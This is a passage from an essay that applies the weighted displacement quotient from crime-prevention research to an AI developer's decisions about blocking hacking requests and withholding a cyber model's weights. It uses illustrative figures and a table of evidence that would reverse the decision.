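Dividing by the control removes changes that would have happened anyway. If crime fell in the target area, a positive WDQ means it fell in the buffer too, and a negative one means some crime moved there. At −1, the increase in the buffer cancels the whole gain. If crime did not fall in the target area, the quotient can't show displacement, because the intervention prevented no crime that could have moved.

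In one project, which included better lighting and fencing, crime fell from 207 incidents to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports a WDQ of 0.411 for this project, but its own figures give about 0.26. Both values indicate that the buffer benefited. If the target area and buffer had followed the control area's trend, they would have had about 130 more incidents in total.

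The WDQ is the displacement fraction with the sign reversed, with the control area standing in for the comparison case. Suppose a developer blocks hacking questions on its hosted model and everyone moves, if they move at all, to one open-weight model. The developer uses requests about ordinary programming as its control and assumes that hacking requests would otherwise have grown at the same rate. These numbers are invented:

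| Monthly requests | Before | After | Expected without the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, hosted model | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Hacking, open-weight model | 2,000 | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| Ordinary programming (control) | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The block cut requests to the hosted model by 1,000 and raised requests to the open-weight model by 500. The WDQ is −0.5, so d is 0.5. Without the control for comparison, the developer would divide a rise of 900 by a fall of 800 and conclude that more activity had appeared elsewhere than the block had stopped.

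The middle row is hard to measure because nobody can count requests to a model that people run on their own computers. Suppose the developer can see only a fifth of the requests to the open-weight model, from hosting companies that share their figures. It would count 400 before the block and 580 after, and calculate a d of 0.1 instead of 0.5. If more users had moved to private computers, so that the developer saw only 15 percent of requests after the block, it would count 435. The WDQ would then be slightly positive, and the developer would wrongly conclude that its block had reduced hacking requests on both models.

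Choosing the buffer is harder too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises evaluators to look wherever they have a logical reason to expect displacement, even some distance away. For AI, that could mean looking at a dozen models, and a model that receives displaced users can't also serve as a control. ArcGIS's *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference* describes a later method by Wheeler and Ratcliffe that adds a displacement zone around the control area and provides a statistical test, but still needs counts from every zone.

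The WDQ also doesn't work for the decision about the cyber model's weights, because nobody was using them beforehand, so the formula would divide by zero. It suits restrictions on services that people already use.

### What would reverse the decision

For the cyber model, the developer can check each part of its forecast separately and decide beforehand which results would change its mind.

| Recorded forecast | What to check | Result that would change the decision |
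|---|---|---|
| Rival publishes an equal model after three months | Rival's announcements and monthly tests of new models | An equal model is public, so keeping the weights private no longer prevents break-ins |
| d × r is below 1 for casual offenders | Attacks traced to other models, and the damage they did | Casual offenders do as much damage with those models as they would have with the new weights |
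| Lost defense costs one break-in a month | Survey of researchers who wanted the weights | The loss exceeds four break-ins a month |
| Rival does not cut its safety work | Outside evaluators' reports, if available | Good evidence that the rival is rushing because the weights are private |

The developer should first review the decision after two months, before the rival's expected release. A review after a year would come nine months after the benefit is forecast to end. The developer should also review the decision as soon as any result in the table appears.

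If researchers turn out to be losing more defensive work than expected, the developer can first offer them access on locked-down computers, and withdraw that access if something goes wrong. It should want stronger evidence before publishing the weights, because it could never withdraw them.

Some evidence will also arrive too late to help. If the rival has already published a carelessly built model, the developer can't undo the harm by publishing its own. It would need to know that the rival was rushing while the rival was still preparing its release, so the rival's planned release date and safety tests are more useful to it than a year-end count of break-ins.
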